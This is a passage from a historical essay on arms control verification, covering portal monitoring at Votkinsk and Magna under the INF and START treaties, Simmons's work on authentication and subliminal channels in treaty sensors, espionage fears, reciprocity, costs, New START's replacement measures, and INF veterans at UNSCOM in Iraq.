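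Ritter blames the American side for most of CargoScan's delays. He writes that it failed to provide technical documents the treaty required and that Sandia National Laboratories, the US nuclear weapons laboratory that helped develop CargoScan, was slow to get it ready. His charge is more credible because he was an American inspector criticising his own side. However, Harahan does not mention missing documents, and Lifflander attributes the delay to the machine's complexity and the long negotiations over details.

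If manuals were missing, the Soviet side would have had a sound reason under the memorandum to refuse the scan. Otherwise, American lateness explains only why the dispute arose in 1990 and not a year earlier.

The United States had insisted on similar assurances for its own plant at Magna. If Soviet inspectors there ever wanted the X-ray machine they had agreed to do without, they would first have to describe how it stored and reviewed its data, how its safety interlocks worked and what stopped it from imaging forbidden areas. The February objections raised much the same issues, so they are hard to dismiss as pretexts.

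The Soviets most likely refused because the procedures were unfinished. If their government had opposed imaging altogether, the experts probably would not have settled the matter in five days without reducing what CargoScan could do. Soviet officials would not leave the procedures for later because they were concerned about the missile's design and its fuel. Both sides were also short of time. The Soviet Defence Ministry was fining the plant for late missiles, and Washington needed to show the treaty's critics a working machine.

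### Making sensor data readable and hard to forge

The argument about magnetic tape was one example of a general problem with monitoring equipment on another state's territory. The host wants to read everything the equipment records or sends, because otherwise it cannot rule out espionage. The inspecting party needs to know that the host has not faked or altered the data. Ordinary encryption would protect the data from forgery but would also stop the host from reading it.

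Sandia had faced this problem before the INF Treaty. In the late 1970s it built an unattended station for monitoring underground nuclear tests from inside another country, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* recounts. It later built the prototype for the Votkinsk portal. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the laboratory, worked on a method called authentication without secrecy, in which the host can read each message but cannot forge one. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example with a 48-bit message, which could be a sensor reading:

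1. The sensor adds 16 zeros to the reading, making a block of 64 bits. The receiver knows to expect the zeros.
2. The sensor encrypts the whole block with a secret key. The encryption mixes the reading and the zeros together, so nobody can cut the zeros off and attach them to a false reading.
3. The host decrypts the block, compares the reading with what it expected, and passes the encrypted version on.
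4. The receiver decrypts it too and accepts the reading only if the 16 zeros are there.

Someone without the encryption key can only guess at a block that will decrypt correctly. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible blocks, 2⁴⁸ are acceptable, so each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. A longer string of zeros would reduce that chance.

Giving the host a key at the third step is difficult in older systems because the same key encrypts and decrypts. A host that had the key in advance could forge readings, so the other side would hand it over only after each message had gone. Until then, the host would have to trust that the message contained only readings. Public-key cryptography removes this delay by using one key to encrypt and another to decrypt. The host can hold the decryption key from the start and read every message before forwarding it, but it cannot forge messages because it cannot work out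 the encryption key.

### A message hidden in the signature

Simmons found that even this arrangement could conceal a message. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and blocks made with either one decrypt to the same reading. It uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host decrypts the block and sees only the correct reading. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, encrypts the reading again with each of them to learn which one the sensor used. Each reading then carries one hidden bit, and with more keys it could carry more bits.

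Simmons called this a subliminal channel. A host who knows that such channels are possible may still be unable to tell whether a particular device has one. Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel could be as hard as breaking the encryption.

Digital signatures, which are numbers attached to a readable message to prove who sent it, offered much more room. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, everyone knows a prime number *p* and a base *w*. The sender chooses a secret number *u* and publishes *k* = *w*ᵘ, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. To sign a message *m*, the sender picks a random number *r*, computes *x* = *w*ʳ in the same way, and finds a *y* that satisfies

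*m* = *ux* + *ry* (modulo *p* − 1).

The signature is the pair *x* and *y*. Anyone can verify it by checking that *k*ˣ × *x*ʸ and *w*ᵐ leave the same remainder after division by *p*.

To hide a message, the sender uses it in place of the random number *r*. For example, let *p* = 11, *w* = 2 and *u* = 3, so that *k* = 8. The sensor reading is 4 and the hidden message is 7. Dividing 2⁷ = 128 by 11 leaves a remainder of 7, so *x* = 7, and *y* = 9 satisfies the equation. The host checks the signature, finds a remainder of 5 on both sides, and accepts it as genuine. A receiver who knows *u* subtracts *ux* = 3 × 7 from 4, which gives 3 modulo 10, and then finds the number that gives 3 modulo 10 when multiplied by 9, which is the hidden message, 7.

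Real systems use numbers so large that the host cannot recover *r* from *x*. A hidden message can be about as long as the open one, and the signature still passes every check the host can run.

The worry that a verification device could leak secrets first arose over American missiles. In 1978 the United States considered letting the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, according to Simmons's *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). The Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that the Americans could not forge. A Soviet device that produced the signatures could have used them to reveal where the missiles were, according to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), which draws on Simmons's history. The National Security Agency, which handles American codes and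 signals intelligence, accepted that leaking locations this way worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a scheme that came out of Simmons's work on forgery. The scheme links two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. No party has to keep any of the data secret from another, and nobody can forge the data undetectably unless all the parties collude. A host that feared a hidden channel would still want its experts to examine how the other side's equipment chose its supposedly random numbers.

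### What the Americans installed

The memorandum's detailed equipment list for Votkinsk contains no authentication devices. Either side could add them later if both agreed on how they would work, but none of the public accounts of the INF portal describes anyone doing so. Simmons's method was available when the Americans equipped the portal, but there is no evidence that they used it there.

Votkinsk had less need for safeguards against falsified data than an unattended station would. Short fibre-optic cables ran from the sensors to a data centre that American inspectors staffed around the clock, so Soviet technicians would have had trouble feeding in false signals unnoticed. The two signatures on each paper copy of an X-ray image also gave some protection. The Soviet side could see what the Americans had recorded, and neither side could later alter its copy without the other being able to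 prove it.

A hidden channel would have added little at Votkinsk, because the resident inspectors could already carry notes to the embassy, and Soviet officials had no right to read them. Such a channel is more dangerous where a sealed instrument operates unattended and its signed messages are the only information that leaves the site.

The United States Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists authentication devices among the American equipment. It allowed monitors to use them at the portal and along the perimeter, and required them at the road exits, where monitors might not always be present. Both countries' monitors also had to send their data home unencrypted over the dedicated telephone lines and satellite links, so the host could read it. The annex does not show whether the monitors installed any of this equipment.

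Later designers tried to give hosts more control over the data. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes the Red Box, an American device that combines secret and public keys. The host can review sensor data and remove sensitive parts before passing it on, and the monitoring side can still confirm that the rest is genuine. At Votkinsk, the inspectors had to erase an entire X-ray image if it showed too much.

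## Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant in Utah

In Utah the United States faced the same problem as Soviet officials at Votkinsk. Foreign inspectors, some of whom might be spies, would live for years near a plant that still made rocket motors. The plant also belonged to a private company that had no part in negotiating the treaty. According to Harahan's history on the Federation of American Scientists site, it was the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously.

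### Which shipments the inspectors could see

Magna was an industrial town of 22,000 people in the foothills of the Rocky Mountains. The Hercules complex there, the Bacchus Works, included several plants that made rocket motors. Soviet inspectors had the right to monitor only Plant Number 1, where Hercules had made motors for the Pershing II.

Hercules reportedly also worked on motors for the Trident II, the US Navy's newest submarine-launched missile. Harahan and Lajoie both mention that the complex still made other motors, but neither says for which missiles. No public account of the portal identifies a secret programme at the site, so it is unclear whether any Trident work was done in Plant Number 1 or elsewhere in the complex.

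Soviet inspectors could have measured a Trident II first stage if it had come out of Plant Number 1. That missile is about 2.1 metres in diameter, roughly twice as wide as the Pershing II stage they were looking for. A motor made elsewhere in the works could leave without passing the inspectors.

Before the inspectors arrived, Hercules and OSIA's local detachment separated Plant Number 1 from the rest of the works. The history on the Federation of American Scientists site describes a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the plant's 185 acres. The United States also built a single portal road, and every vehicle large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage had to leave by it. According to Lajoie, smaller items left by two other exits, which Soviet inspectors also watched.

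Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, so one left every 20 to 25 minutes on average, day and night. The inspectors could watch them all but could look inside only those above the size limit, so small components could leave unexamined. The minimum length was 3.68 metres, the length of the Pershing II's first stage, until the December 1989 memorandum lowered it to 3.25 metres, according to a page of the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

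When a large load left the plant, the inspectors measured it with a tape and a fixed rod. A photograph in the chapter posted on the Federation of American Scientists website shows them in anti-static suits, examining a rocket motor from the plant at close range while an American linguist helps answer a question.

An engineer in that position could have noticed what the casing was made of, how its sections joined and how the company packed it for transport. A count of large motors would also have given the Soviet government a rough idea of the plant's output, much as the canister count did for the Americans at Votkinsk. These are inferences, since the public accounts do not include the number of large motors that left Plant Number 1 or any conclusions Soviet analysts drew from them.

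### The decision to do without X-rays

Soviet inspectors had agreed to do without an X-ray machine, and they had little need for one. The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so the inspectors could check compliance with a tape measure.

The Soviet government's decision not to install an X-ray machine at Magna is some evidence that it did not see the site mainly as a chance to study American motors. X-rays could have shown the hollow channel in a motor's propellant.

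But a government with that aim might also have declined X-ray imaging. The United States would very likely have confined Soviet X-rays to a small part of each motor, as the Soviet Union did with American X-rays. If the Soviet Union had demanded wider images at Magna, it would have found it harder to refuse them at Votkinsk, where it had a modern missile to protect. A missile engineer might also have learned more from seeing each large stage directly, which the Soviet side was allowed to do in exchange, than from an X-ray image of a narrow strip.

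The Soviet Union evidently did not use its rights at Magna as fully as it could have. That counts against the idea that it wanted all the technical information it could get through the treaty, but Soviet officials may still have been interested in American motors.

### Preparing the workforce and checking the building

Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski of the US Navy led the OSIA detachment at Magna, a small staff of technical managers, contract specialists and security people. The detachment worked with Hercules to train all its employees and senior managers in the treaty and in security precautions. Harahan does not describe the training, but it presumably covered what employees could discuss with an inspector and whom to tell if the inspector showed too much interest in their work.

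It made sense to train people who would never meet an inspector. At least 17 Americans came under suspicion of espionage or under counterintelligence investigation in 1987 and 1988, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989). Most had volunteered their services to a foreign government, and most had done so for money. An employee with debts might therefore have approached the Soviet team first. A fence and escorts could make such a meeting difficult, but the company also needed his colleagues to notice that something was wrong.

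Before the first team arrived, the United States deliberately gave the Soviet side diagrams of the perimeter and portal roads and photographs of the types of vehicle that would leave the plant. The inspectors needed these to do their job. Providing them early also let American officials choose what the pictures showed and may have prevented arguments at the gate over an unfamiliar truck.

The Soviet inspectors brought their own building, which arrived by air in late July 1988 as four prefabricated modules, along with two small booths for watching the other exits. American officials inspected all of it at the airport before it went to Magna. Harahan does not say what they were looking for, but they had reason to worry about hidden equipment, because the Senate committee had just investigated Soviet listening devices in the unfinished American embassy in Moscow and recommended demolishing the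 building. Equipment hidden in the modules would have been within sight of a missile plant, where it might have picked up radio traffic or other signals.

The modules went onto concrete foundations in early October. The American escort team, with help from the inspectors, installed the electrical wiring, backup generators and monitoring equipment. The work gave the Americans a second chance to look inside the building. By mid-October the Soviet team was using the building to monitor traffic.

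After the inspectors left in 2001, the building was stored at Wendover, Utah, with its original furniture and monitoring equipment, according to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*. The inspectors are unlikely to have left any secret equipment behind, since they had plenty of time to remove it.

### Escorts, apartments and invitations

In his talk during the treaty's first year, Lajoie said his task as host was to "facilitate and control the Soviet inspectors". An escort could put the United States in breach of the treaty by obstructing a legitimate measurement, or reveal more than the treaty required by being too obliging.

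American officials met the Soviet inspectors at the plane, and customs officers routinely searched the inspectors' luggage and equipment. Lajoie assigned about as many Americans to the Magna portal as there were Soviet inspectors. On site, the escorts watched the inspectors work and confirmed their measurements, according to the first-year account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

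The first team lived in the Sun Arbor Apartments in Salt Lake City. American officials offered two sites for permanent housing, and the Soviet side chose five acres in West Jordan, a small town about eight miles southeast of Magna. The complex had a clubhouse, swimming pool, spa, jogging path and tennis court. The inspectors moved in on 18 April 1989.

Housing the Soviet inspectors in West Jordan involved a security trade-off. They could not watch the Hercules plant from home, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk lived in front of the plant and could see its gate when off duty. But the Soviets saw much more of the surrounding area than the Americans did, including whatever lay along the road to work. They must also have suspected that apartments built by the American government contained microphones, though there is no public evidence of any.

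Utah residents were curious about the inspectors and mostly welcomed them. The Deseret News reported that thirteen schoolchildren met the first team at the airstrip with a banner, and that Magna's children had folded 1,000 paper cranes for them as symbols of peace. OSIA's office soon received invitations for the inspectors to speak, attend local events and visit families. The Soviet team chief decided which to accept, and OSIA provided the transport and escorts. The inspectors spoke to service clubs and business groups, answered questions at a Unitarian church and particularly enjoyed sports events.

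OSIA did not allow inspectors to visit private homes, where two people could talk in the kitchen while the escort sat in the living room. At a church or a baseball game, an escort could see who spoke to an inspector and for how long. The Soviet team chief's control over invitations may have served a similar purpose for his own government, which also had to worry about recruitment and defection.

Most of the surviving local paperwork concerns these events. The state archive holds ten folders of correspondence about the inspectors' civic and social activities, according to the Utah State Historical Society's *The United States On-Site Inspection Agency Records, 1988-1992* (2000). The other two items in the collection are histories. Someone who relied on this archive alone would get a friendly picture of the inspectors' stay, because any security files would have gone elsewhere.

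The United States later relaxed the travel rules. By 2001 Russian inspectors could visit every national park in Utah and the places in between if a government escort went with them, according to a Deseret News article on their departure. The United States thus kept control over whom they met.

### Fears that the inspectors were spies

Before the Senate approved the treaty, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, while the United States would send hired technicians. He worried about the defence companies within the 50 kilometres that the inspectors could travel. Hatch was right that most of the Americans would be technicians, but several of the officers in charge of them had backgrounds in intelligence. There is too little evidence about the Soviet team to tell whether he was right about its inspectors.

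The FBI had a particular reason to dislike the arrangement. In 1986 the United States expelled 13 Soviet diplomats and permanently cut the staff of the Soviet consulate in San Francisco from 41 to 26, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared*. Two years later, the treaty let the Soviet Union keep up to 30 inspectors in Utah, more than it could have at the consulate.

The same article reported that the FBI believed intelligence officers traditionally held about 35 per cent of Soviet diplomatic posts. At that share, a full team at Magna would include ten or eleven intelligence officers. But the inspectors were not diplomats, and the Soviet government needed people who could check rocket motors, so the figure only suggests what the FBI might have expected. James Geer, head of the FBI's intelligence division, said that Soviet services could use visiting delegations to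 make up for the expelled diplomats, but he was speaking about California and did not mention the Utah inspectors.

In July 1988 a team of ten Soviet INF inspectors inspected the General Dynamics plant in San Diego, California. An unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times that there would be "FBI agents hanging from the rafters" whenever the Soviets came. He also said the visitors would be ten of the KGB's best officers, but the article gave no evidence for this.

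His remarks are poor evidence about Magna because the risks were different. The visitors in San Diego went inside a working plant for only a day or two, while the resident inspectors at Magna could not enter the plant but had months to study its traffic and meet people. FBI agents could also watch a visiting team for its entire stay much more easily than they could watch 30 residents for years.

The FBI had Curran at OSIA and an office in Salt Lake City that Ritter dealt with. But none of the public accounts describes what FBI agents did at Magna, including whether they interviewed Hercules employees, followed the inspectors on outings or listened to their conversations.

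Counterintelligence experts testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence about the threat from Soviet inspectors in the United States and the threat to American inspectors in the Soviet Union. The committee's 350-page classified report on the treaty covered the security implications of portal monitoring. That report would be the best place to learn whether officials expected the KGB to use Magna as an outpost, but the committee made only general conclusions public.

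### No public case of spying at Magna

The public sources examined here record no attempt by a Soviet inspector at Magna to steal secrets or recruit an American, and no case of the United States expelling one of the inspectors or trying to recruit one. None of the espionage cases that the Senate committee summarised for 1987 and 1988 involved Hercules or the INF inspectors, but those years included only the first six months of monitoring.

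The list of Soviet team leaders on FAS's site provides a little more evidence. Five of the nine men who led the team before June 1991 came back for at least one more tour. The United States could have removed any of them or refused to have them back, so it evidently had no objection strong enough to act on. The list doesn't cover the rest of the team, and an intelligence officer might well have preferred a less prominent job than team leader.

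Soviet intelligence services had good reasons not to take risks at Magna. Inspectors there had escorts and knew that the FBI was interested in them, and spying at the plant could have caused an international incident. Much of what the services wanted was also available elsewhere, such as in technical journals. According to a declassified CIA booklet described in the Los Angeles Times article, about 90 per cent of the material they collected in the late 1970s and early 1980s was unclassified.

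But the lack of a public case does not prove that nobody tried. The treaty let the host remove an inspector without a public explanation. The host could also have discreetly asked that he not return, and the team's regular rotation would have hidden the request. If an employee reported a suspicious conversation, the FBI might have preferred to watch the inspector and learn what he wanted. The intelligence files could contain such cases.

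### How reciprocity restrained each host

American officials also had to consider their own inspectors at Votkinsk, where plant officials could retaliate if the Americans harassed the Soviet team in Utah. Neither host could expect mistreatment to go unanswered because, as Lajoie put it at the time, "we are one year into a 13-year relationship".

News passed quickly between the two sites. Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently raised their colleagues' treatment at Magna with Colonels Englund and Connell. When either man returned to Washington, he often flew on to Utah to check on the inspections and escorting there. Because OSIA handled both inspecting and hosting, Lajoie could influence what he called "both sides of the coin". The agency also had more reason to care about a cancelled outing for its inspectors at Votkinsk than it would have had if it only guarded American secrets.

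In February 1988, before any inspectors moved in, Vladimir Sadovnikov, the head of the Votkinsk plant's parent organisation, visited Magna with two other Soviet officials to discuss site preparations and medical care. American officials had made a similar visit to Votkinsk two weeks earlier. On his visit, Sadovnikov could compare the plants and see what the Americans were offering Soviet inspectors before he had to settle the arrangements for American inspectors at Votkinsk.

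There was also political pressure for equal treatment. The Altus Times (1987) reported that in December 1987 Senator Jake Garn, also of Utah, said he would not approve the treaty until he was sure that Americans at Votkinsk would have the same access and freedom as Soviet inspectors at Magna. His demand made tighter limits on the Soviet team less attractive, because any restriction in Utah could also be applied to the Americans at Votkinsk.

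Housing is the clearest documented example of reciprocity. The two inspection agencies agreed that each host would build permanent housing within a year and that the inspecting party would pay for it. The Americans at Votkinsk moved into theirs about two weeks before the Soviet team moved to West Jordan. The Soviet team's suburban housing had a swimming pool, while the American housing outside the Votkinsk missile factory had a sauna. Reciprocity allowed such differences as long as each side accepted the other's arrangements as a fair match.

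Several U.S. agencies also coordinated their answers to Soviet questions. According to the account on the Federation of American Scientists site, officials applied two principles to one issue after another, adherence to the treaty and equal treatment for the two teams. The treaty set the minimum each host had to provide, and equal treatment mattered most for the many matters it left to the host's discretion, such as outings, meals and the speed of repairs.

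Reciprocity also discouraged spying, because if an inspector was caught, his country could lose one of its posts or the incident could provoke an expulsion at the other plant. But fear of retaliation also gave hosts a reason to deal with suspected spies quietly. Reciprocity may therefore have both reduced the number of incidents and hidden some that occurred.

The restraint was probably stronger on the American side, because the portal at Votkinsk was worth more for verification than the one at Magna, and the United States would have lost more if a quarrel had closed both. This may be why the United States apparently did not retaliate against the Soviet team in Utah during the X-ray dispute of March 1990; Harahan mentions no retaliation.

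### What hosting cost

No public account gives the inspections' total cost to Hercules. The company had to train its whole workforce, send large loads out by one road and wait while inspectors measured them. Its managers also spent months dealing with officials, members of Congress and journalists. Harahan records that Lajoie praised the company's cooperation a week before the inspectors arrived. Harahan adds that this cooperation followed a difficult start, but does not explain the difficulty.

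General Dynamics' experience in San Diego gives some idea of what hosting Soviet inspectors could demand. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reports that George Roos, an executive there, enrolled in Russian lessons and wrote a plan for receiving Soviet teams when he learned they could inspect his plant. The company got four hours' notice of each visit, then had to open a small village of trailers and provide meals, beds, guides and security for an operation involving about 100 people. The Defense Department reimbursed it afterwards.

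Hercules did not have to house its inspectors or let them into its buildings, and it knew they would be there every day. Its burden was therefore steadier and easier to plan for, but it lasted 13 years. The public accounts do not show whether the Defense Department reimbursed Hercules in the same way.

The government's main expense at Magna was probably staff. If Lajoie's force of about 30 Americans had stayed the same size throughout, it would have worked about 390 person-years. OSIA had to provide these staff as well as escorts for visiting teams. According to a summary of its work on the Federation of American Scientists site, it escorted 270 such teams in the United States and Western Europe.

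The government also paid for the portal road and other construction at the site. Under the housing agreement, the Soviet Union was responsible for the $1.6 million cost of the West Jordan apartments, about $53,000 for each of the 30 places.

Auditors could not reliably estimate the total cost of the effort. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a study by Congress's audit office, reported that agencies did not always account for treaty costs separately. The available figures also left out the salaries of full-time military staff, some full-time civilians and everyone on temporary assignment. Because the portal depended on round-the-clock escorts, these omissions could have hidden much of its cost.

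GAO concluded from the INF experience that companies should have a chance to respond to proposals in later treaties that affect their property. At a plant like Hercules, consulting the company could have affected security as well as cost. Managers knew the size of each product and which gate it left by. If negotiators had asked them before fixing the fence line and the size limit, the managers could have pointed out which permitted motors foreign inspectors would see and whether the company could make them elsewhere.

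## Later inspections at Votkinsk and in Iraq

Two later inspection efforts drew directly on the INF experience. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under START, the treaty on long-range weapons. Several INF veterans helped run the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and ballistic missiles.

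Both hosts had reason to think the inspections served American intelligence as well as disarmament. Monitoring at Votkinsk nevertheless continued until its treaty expired, while Iraq shut UNSCOM out in 1998 and the Security Council replaced it the next year.

### Counting mobile missiles under START

Under the INF Treaty, the Americans learned how many SS-25s left Votkinsk while looking for SS-20s. START made counting the missiles a purpose of the monitoring. It allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles and 250 mobile missiles in reserve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 study for Congress. Satellites could not watch the plant all the time, and it was hard to tell from their images which vehicles carried missiles. Russia had therefore agreed to disclose production figures that the Americans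 had earlier collected incidentally.

START also required a record of each new mobile missile's serial number as it left the factory. Inspectors who later visited a missile base could compare the numbers there with the treaty database. In *"Bulava" Was Left Unsupervised*, published in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Litovkin (2009) wrote that the Americans could use their X-ray equipment to establish that the plant had assembled a Topol-M, the SS-25's successor, with a particular serial number, and then check at a base whether that missile was on duty.

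The United States had never deployed a mobile intercontinental missile, so it again had no equivalent plant to offer. To persuade the Soviet Union to accept monitoring, it classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile and gave Soviet monitors access to the plant that made the first stage. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes a summary of the treaty that identifies the plant as Thiokol's at Promontory, Utah. Press reports in 2009 mentioned only the Hercules plant at Magna. Reporters probably confused the INF post with the START one, since they linked the Russians' departure to the end of American missile production.

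The Senate Foreign Relations Committee later called the INF and START verification regimes "an immense success". Its October 2010 report, *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, credits inspectors with showing that some earlier estimates of Soviet weapons production were too high. Inspectors also came to know their military hosts and the daily routine of producing and deploying missiles. The Congressional Research Service reported that START inspectors on both sides learned useful information about weapons, facilities and procedures that was not directly related to the treaty's limits. Collateral collection by START inspectors is therefore publicly documented, although neither document specifies how much of it took place at Votkinsk.

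### Why Russia wanted the monitors to leave

Russia no longer had monitors at any American missile plant after 2001, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk for another eight years. By 2009 the plant was making the Topol-M, the new RS-24 and the submarine-launched Bulava, while the United States was building no new long-range missiles.

According to the Senate committee, Russia had made clear years earlier that it would oppose monitoring at Votkinsk after START expired because Russia had no similar plant to monitor in the United States. A source close to the talks repeated this argument in RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) and added that the two sides could use plenty of other measures.

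Russian negotiators objected in the same way to exchanging telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. They argued that the same rules placed a heavier burden on Russia, which was testing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. Litovkin contrasted the RS-24 and Bulava with America's "antiquated" Minuteman III, about which Russia already had more than enough data. He also suggested that the United States might welcome an end to the exchange, because it was using its own missiles as targets in missile defence tests and the data could help Russia understand those defences. Feinstein (2010), in *New START Treaty*, gave this some support by telling the Senate that a broader exchange might have required data on American interceptors.

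The Carnegie Council's *Possible Attributes of a New Russian-American Treaty on Strategic Offensive Weapons* (2009) reports that some unnamed Russian security officials went further, telling Russian publications that START's terms were so unfavourable as to be almost criminal. Its Russian author rejected that view but agreed that verification had become excessive and should be simplified, partly to save money. Arbatov (2010) wrote that Russia also attached great importance to removing nearly all the old restrictions on where and how it based mobile missiles. Ending the monitoring fitted this wider aim of revealing less about the mobile force.

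Russia objected that the arrangement exposed its new missiles but not those of the United States. This objection did not depend on how the American monitors behaved, and none of these sources describes Russia accusing them of spying.

### The American argument over what was lost

In October 2009 the two governments signed an agreement on closing the portal. Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009) includes the text. The last monitors left on 4 December, the day before START expired. RIA Novosti reported that day that Washington still insisted on staying, which is hard to reconcile with the October agreement. The Senate committee also wrote that neither the Bush nor the Obama administration had insisted on staying.

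The monitoring at Votkinsk had attracted little attention. Three weeks before the monitors left, Lewis (2009) reported in *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* that arms control experts were debating whether any Americans were still there.

Once the closure became public, each party blamed the other. Democrats told The Washington Times (2009) that they were stuck with what the Bush administration had agreed to. Paula DeSutter, who was responsible for verification under Bush, replied that her November 2008 offer to Russia was only a proposal. It left out Votkinsk because the Bush administration did not intend to limit the number of missiles and so had no need to count them. The Obama administration did want such limits, she argued, and should have tried to keep the monitors. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought it was too late to reopen the question.

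DeSutter was right that the new limits gave the United States a stronger reason to count missiles. But her proposal had already weakened the U.S. position, because Russia could point out that the previous administration had been willing to do without the portal.

Republican staff feared that Russia could now build missiles without the United States knowing. One Senate aide warned that Russia could deploy hundreds. Another recalled that the Americans had been "radically bad about estimating" before START, and said that nobody could count mobile missiles from space. American agencies had disagreed widely about the SS-20, which supports his point about the estimates.

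Slower production made the warning less serious. The Soviet Union had built dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding six or seven a year by 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 25 per cent error in an annual estimate of 80 missiles is 20 missiles, but in an estimate of seven it is fewer than two. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, said that the portal dated from a time of worry about large numbers of spare missiles and launchers, which had "proven not to be a genuine worry" (quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation).

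The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of a count at the gate, which was no longer essential for judging compliance but was still good intelligence. Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that the new treaty's inspections and notices would help intelligence collection "above and beyond" what was needed to monitor compliance. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that the United States would be better off with the treaty from an intelligence perspective alone.

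### Notices and serial numbers in place of residents

New START, signed in April 2010 and in force from February 2011, had no resident monitors. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left a factory, including the missile's unique identifier, in effect its serial number. The United States could then point a satellite at the plant and perhaps see the missile leave. A second notice followed when the missile reached its destination, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

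START had used identifiers only for mobile missiles, and New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber under the treaty. The two countries kept a shared database of where each one was and usually had five days to report a change. Each side could also make 18 inspections a year. Ten of these were at operational bases, where the host told inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried and the inspectors chose one missile to check.

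| What the Americans could learn | START, with residents at Votkinsk | New START, without residents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of missiles leaving the plant | Monitors counted them | Russia declared them in advance |
| Serial numbers of new missiles | Monitors recorded those of mobile missiles | Russia supplied them for all types, and inspectors could read them later at bases |
| An undeclared missile leaving the plant | Monitors could find it at the gate | A satellite had to catch it |
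| Mobile missiles leaving base for exercises | Russia gave notice, and inspectors could check them on return | No notice and no special inspection |
| Warheads on a particular missile | Inspectors confirmed that it carried no more than its type's listed number | Russia declared the actual number, and inspectors could check it |

The main weakness was that the Americans no longer had an independent count of new missiles. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service also pointed out that Russia supplied the serial numbers, so the United States could not be certain each number was unique. An extra missile with a duplicate number could pass for the original if inspectors never saw both.

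Inspections did provide a good check on missiles at declared bases. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, also quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calculated the odds of catching Russia if it put undeclared extra warheads on some of its missiles. If it cheated on 10 per cent of them, the chance that ten random inspections would all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so inspectors would have roughly a two-thirds chance of catching it in the first year. If it cheated on 20 per cent, they would have a nearly 90 per cent chance of catching it. The calculation doesn't cover missiles hidden away from the bases, a form of cheating that the portal had helped to prevent.

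The new measures were much easier for the host to control. A notice contained only what the treaty required, while inspectors at the portal could also overhear a manager complaining about fines or see that the night shift had grown. The measures also applied equally to both countries, whatever each was building, which removed Russia's complaint about Votkinsk. But New START revealed more than the portal had about missiles in silos and submarines, so it was not simply a weaker version of START.

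These measures worked only while both governments carried them out. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in violation of New START for refusing inspections, and in February Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told a Senate hearing that nobody had implemented the verification system since then (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

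New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Associated Press reported that Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said the following week that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. It also reported that President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. Keeping to the old limits would not restore the treaty's inspections or notices.

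### INF veterans in Iraq

Colonel Englund became UNSCOM's director of operations in 1991, with Lieutenant Colonel Tom Brock, a former INF team leader, as his principal operations officer. That September Ritter joined them in New York to set up an intelligence unit. Ritter recalled in Truthdig that they modelled UNSCOM's work on the INF Treaty, with separate teams checking whether Iraq's declarations were true.

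Unlike the Soviet Union, Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council had imposed disarmament on it under threat of force. Iraq submitted false declarations to protect what it had kept. Ritter argues that the United States, too, valued inspections less for disarmament than as part of an effort to isolate and overthrow Saddam Hussein.

Ritter claims that Englund and Brock stopped American intelligence agencies from turning UNSCOM into "little more than an intelligence collection resource". Englund, who had once insisted that the counterintelligence officers at Votkinsk answer to him, now wanted UNSCOM to have its own analysts. He believed Iraq would be more likely to cooperate if it saw the inspectors as independent of Washington.

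According to Ritter, the CIA confronted the two officers in November 1991 and accused them of being duped by the Iraqis. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with the officers. The dispute peaked in December, when the CIA proposed a large search for hidden missiles, with American special forces filling many places on the teams. Englund and Brock suspected that the agency wanted to provoke Iraq into ending inspections. Washington ordered the search to go ahead, but Englund gained control of it, and a Norwegian colonel led the team, which found nothing. Brock had left UNSCOM by the end of the month, and Ritter says that the CIA forced him into retirement.

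Ritter's is the only known account of these clashes by a participant, and he wrote it in praise of Englund. He also notes that in March 1992, three months after the failed search, Iraq admitted leaving nearly 100 ballistic missiles and six mobile launchers out of its first declarations. The CIA may have been wrong about where the missiles were, or whether they still existed, but it had good reason to think that Iraq was lying about them.

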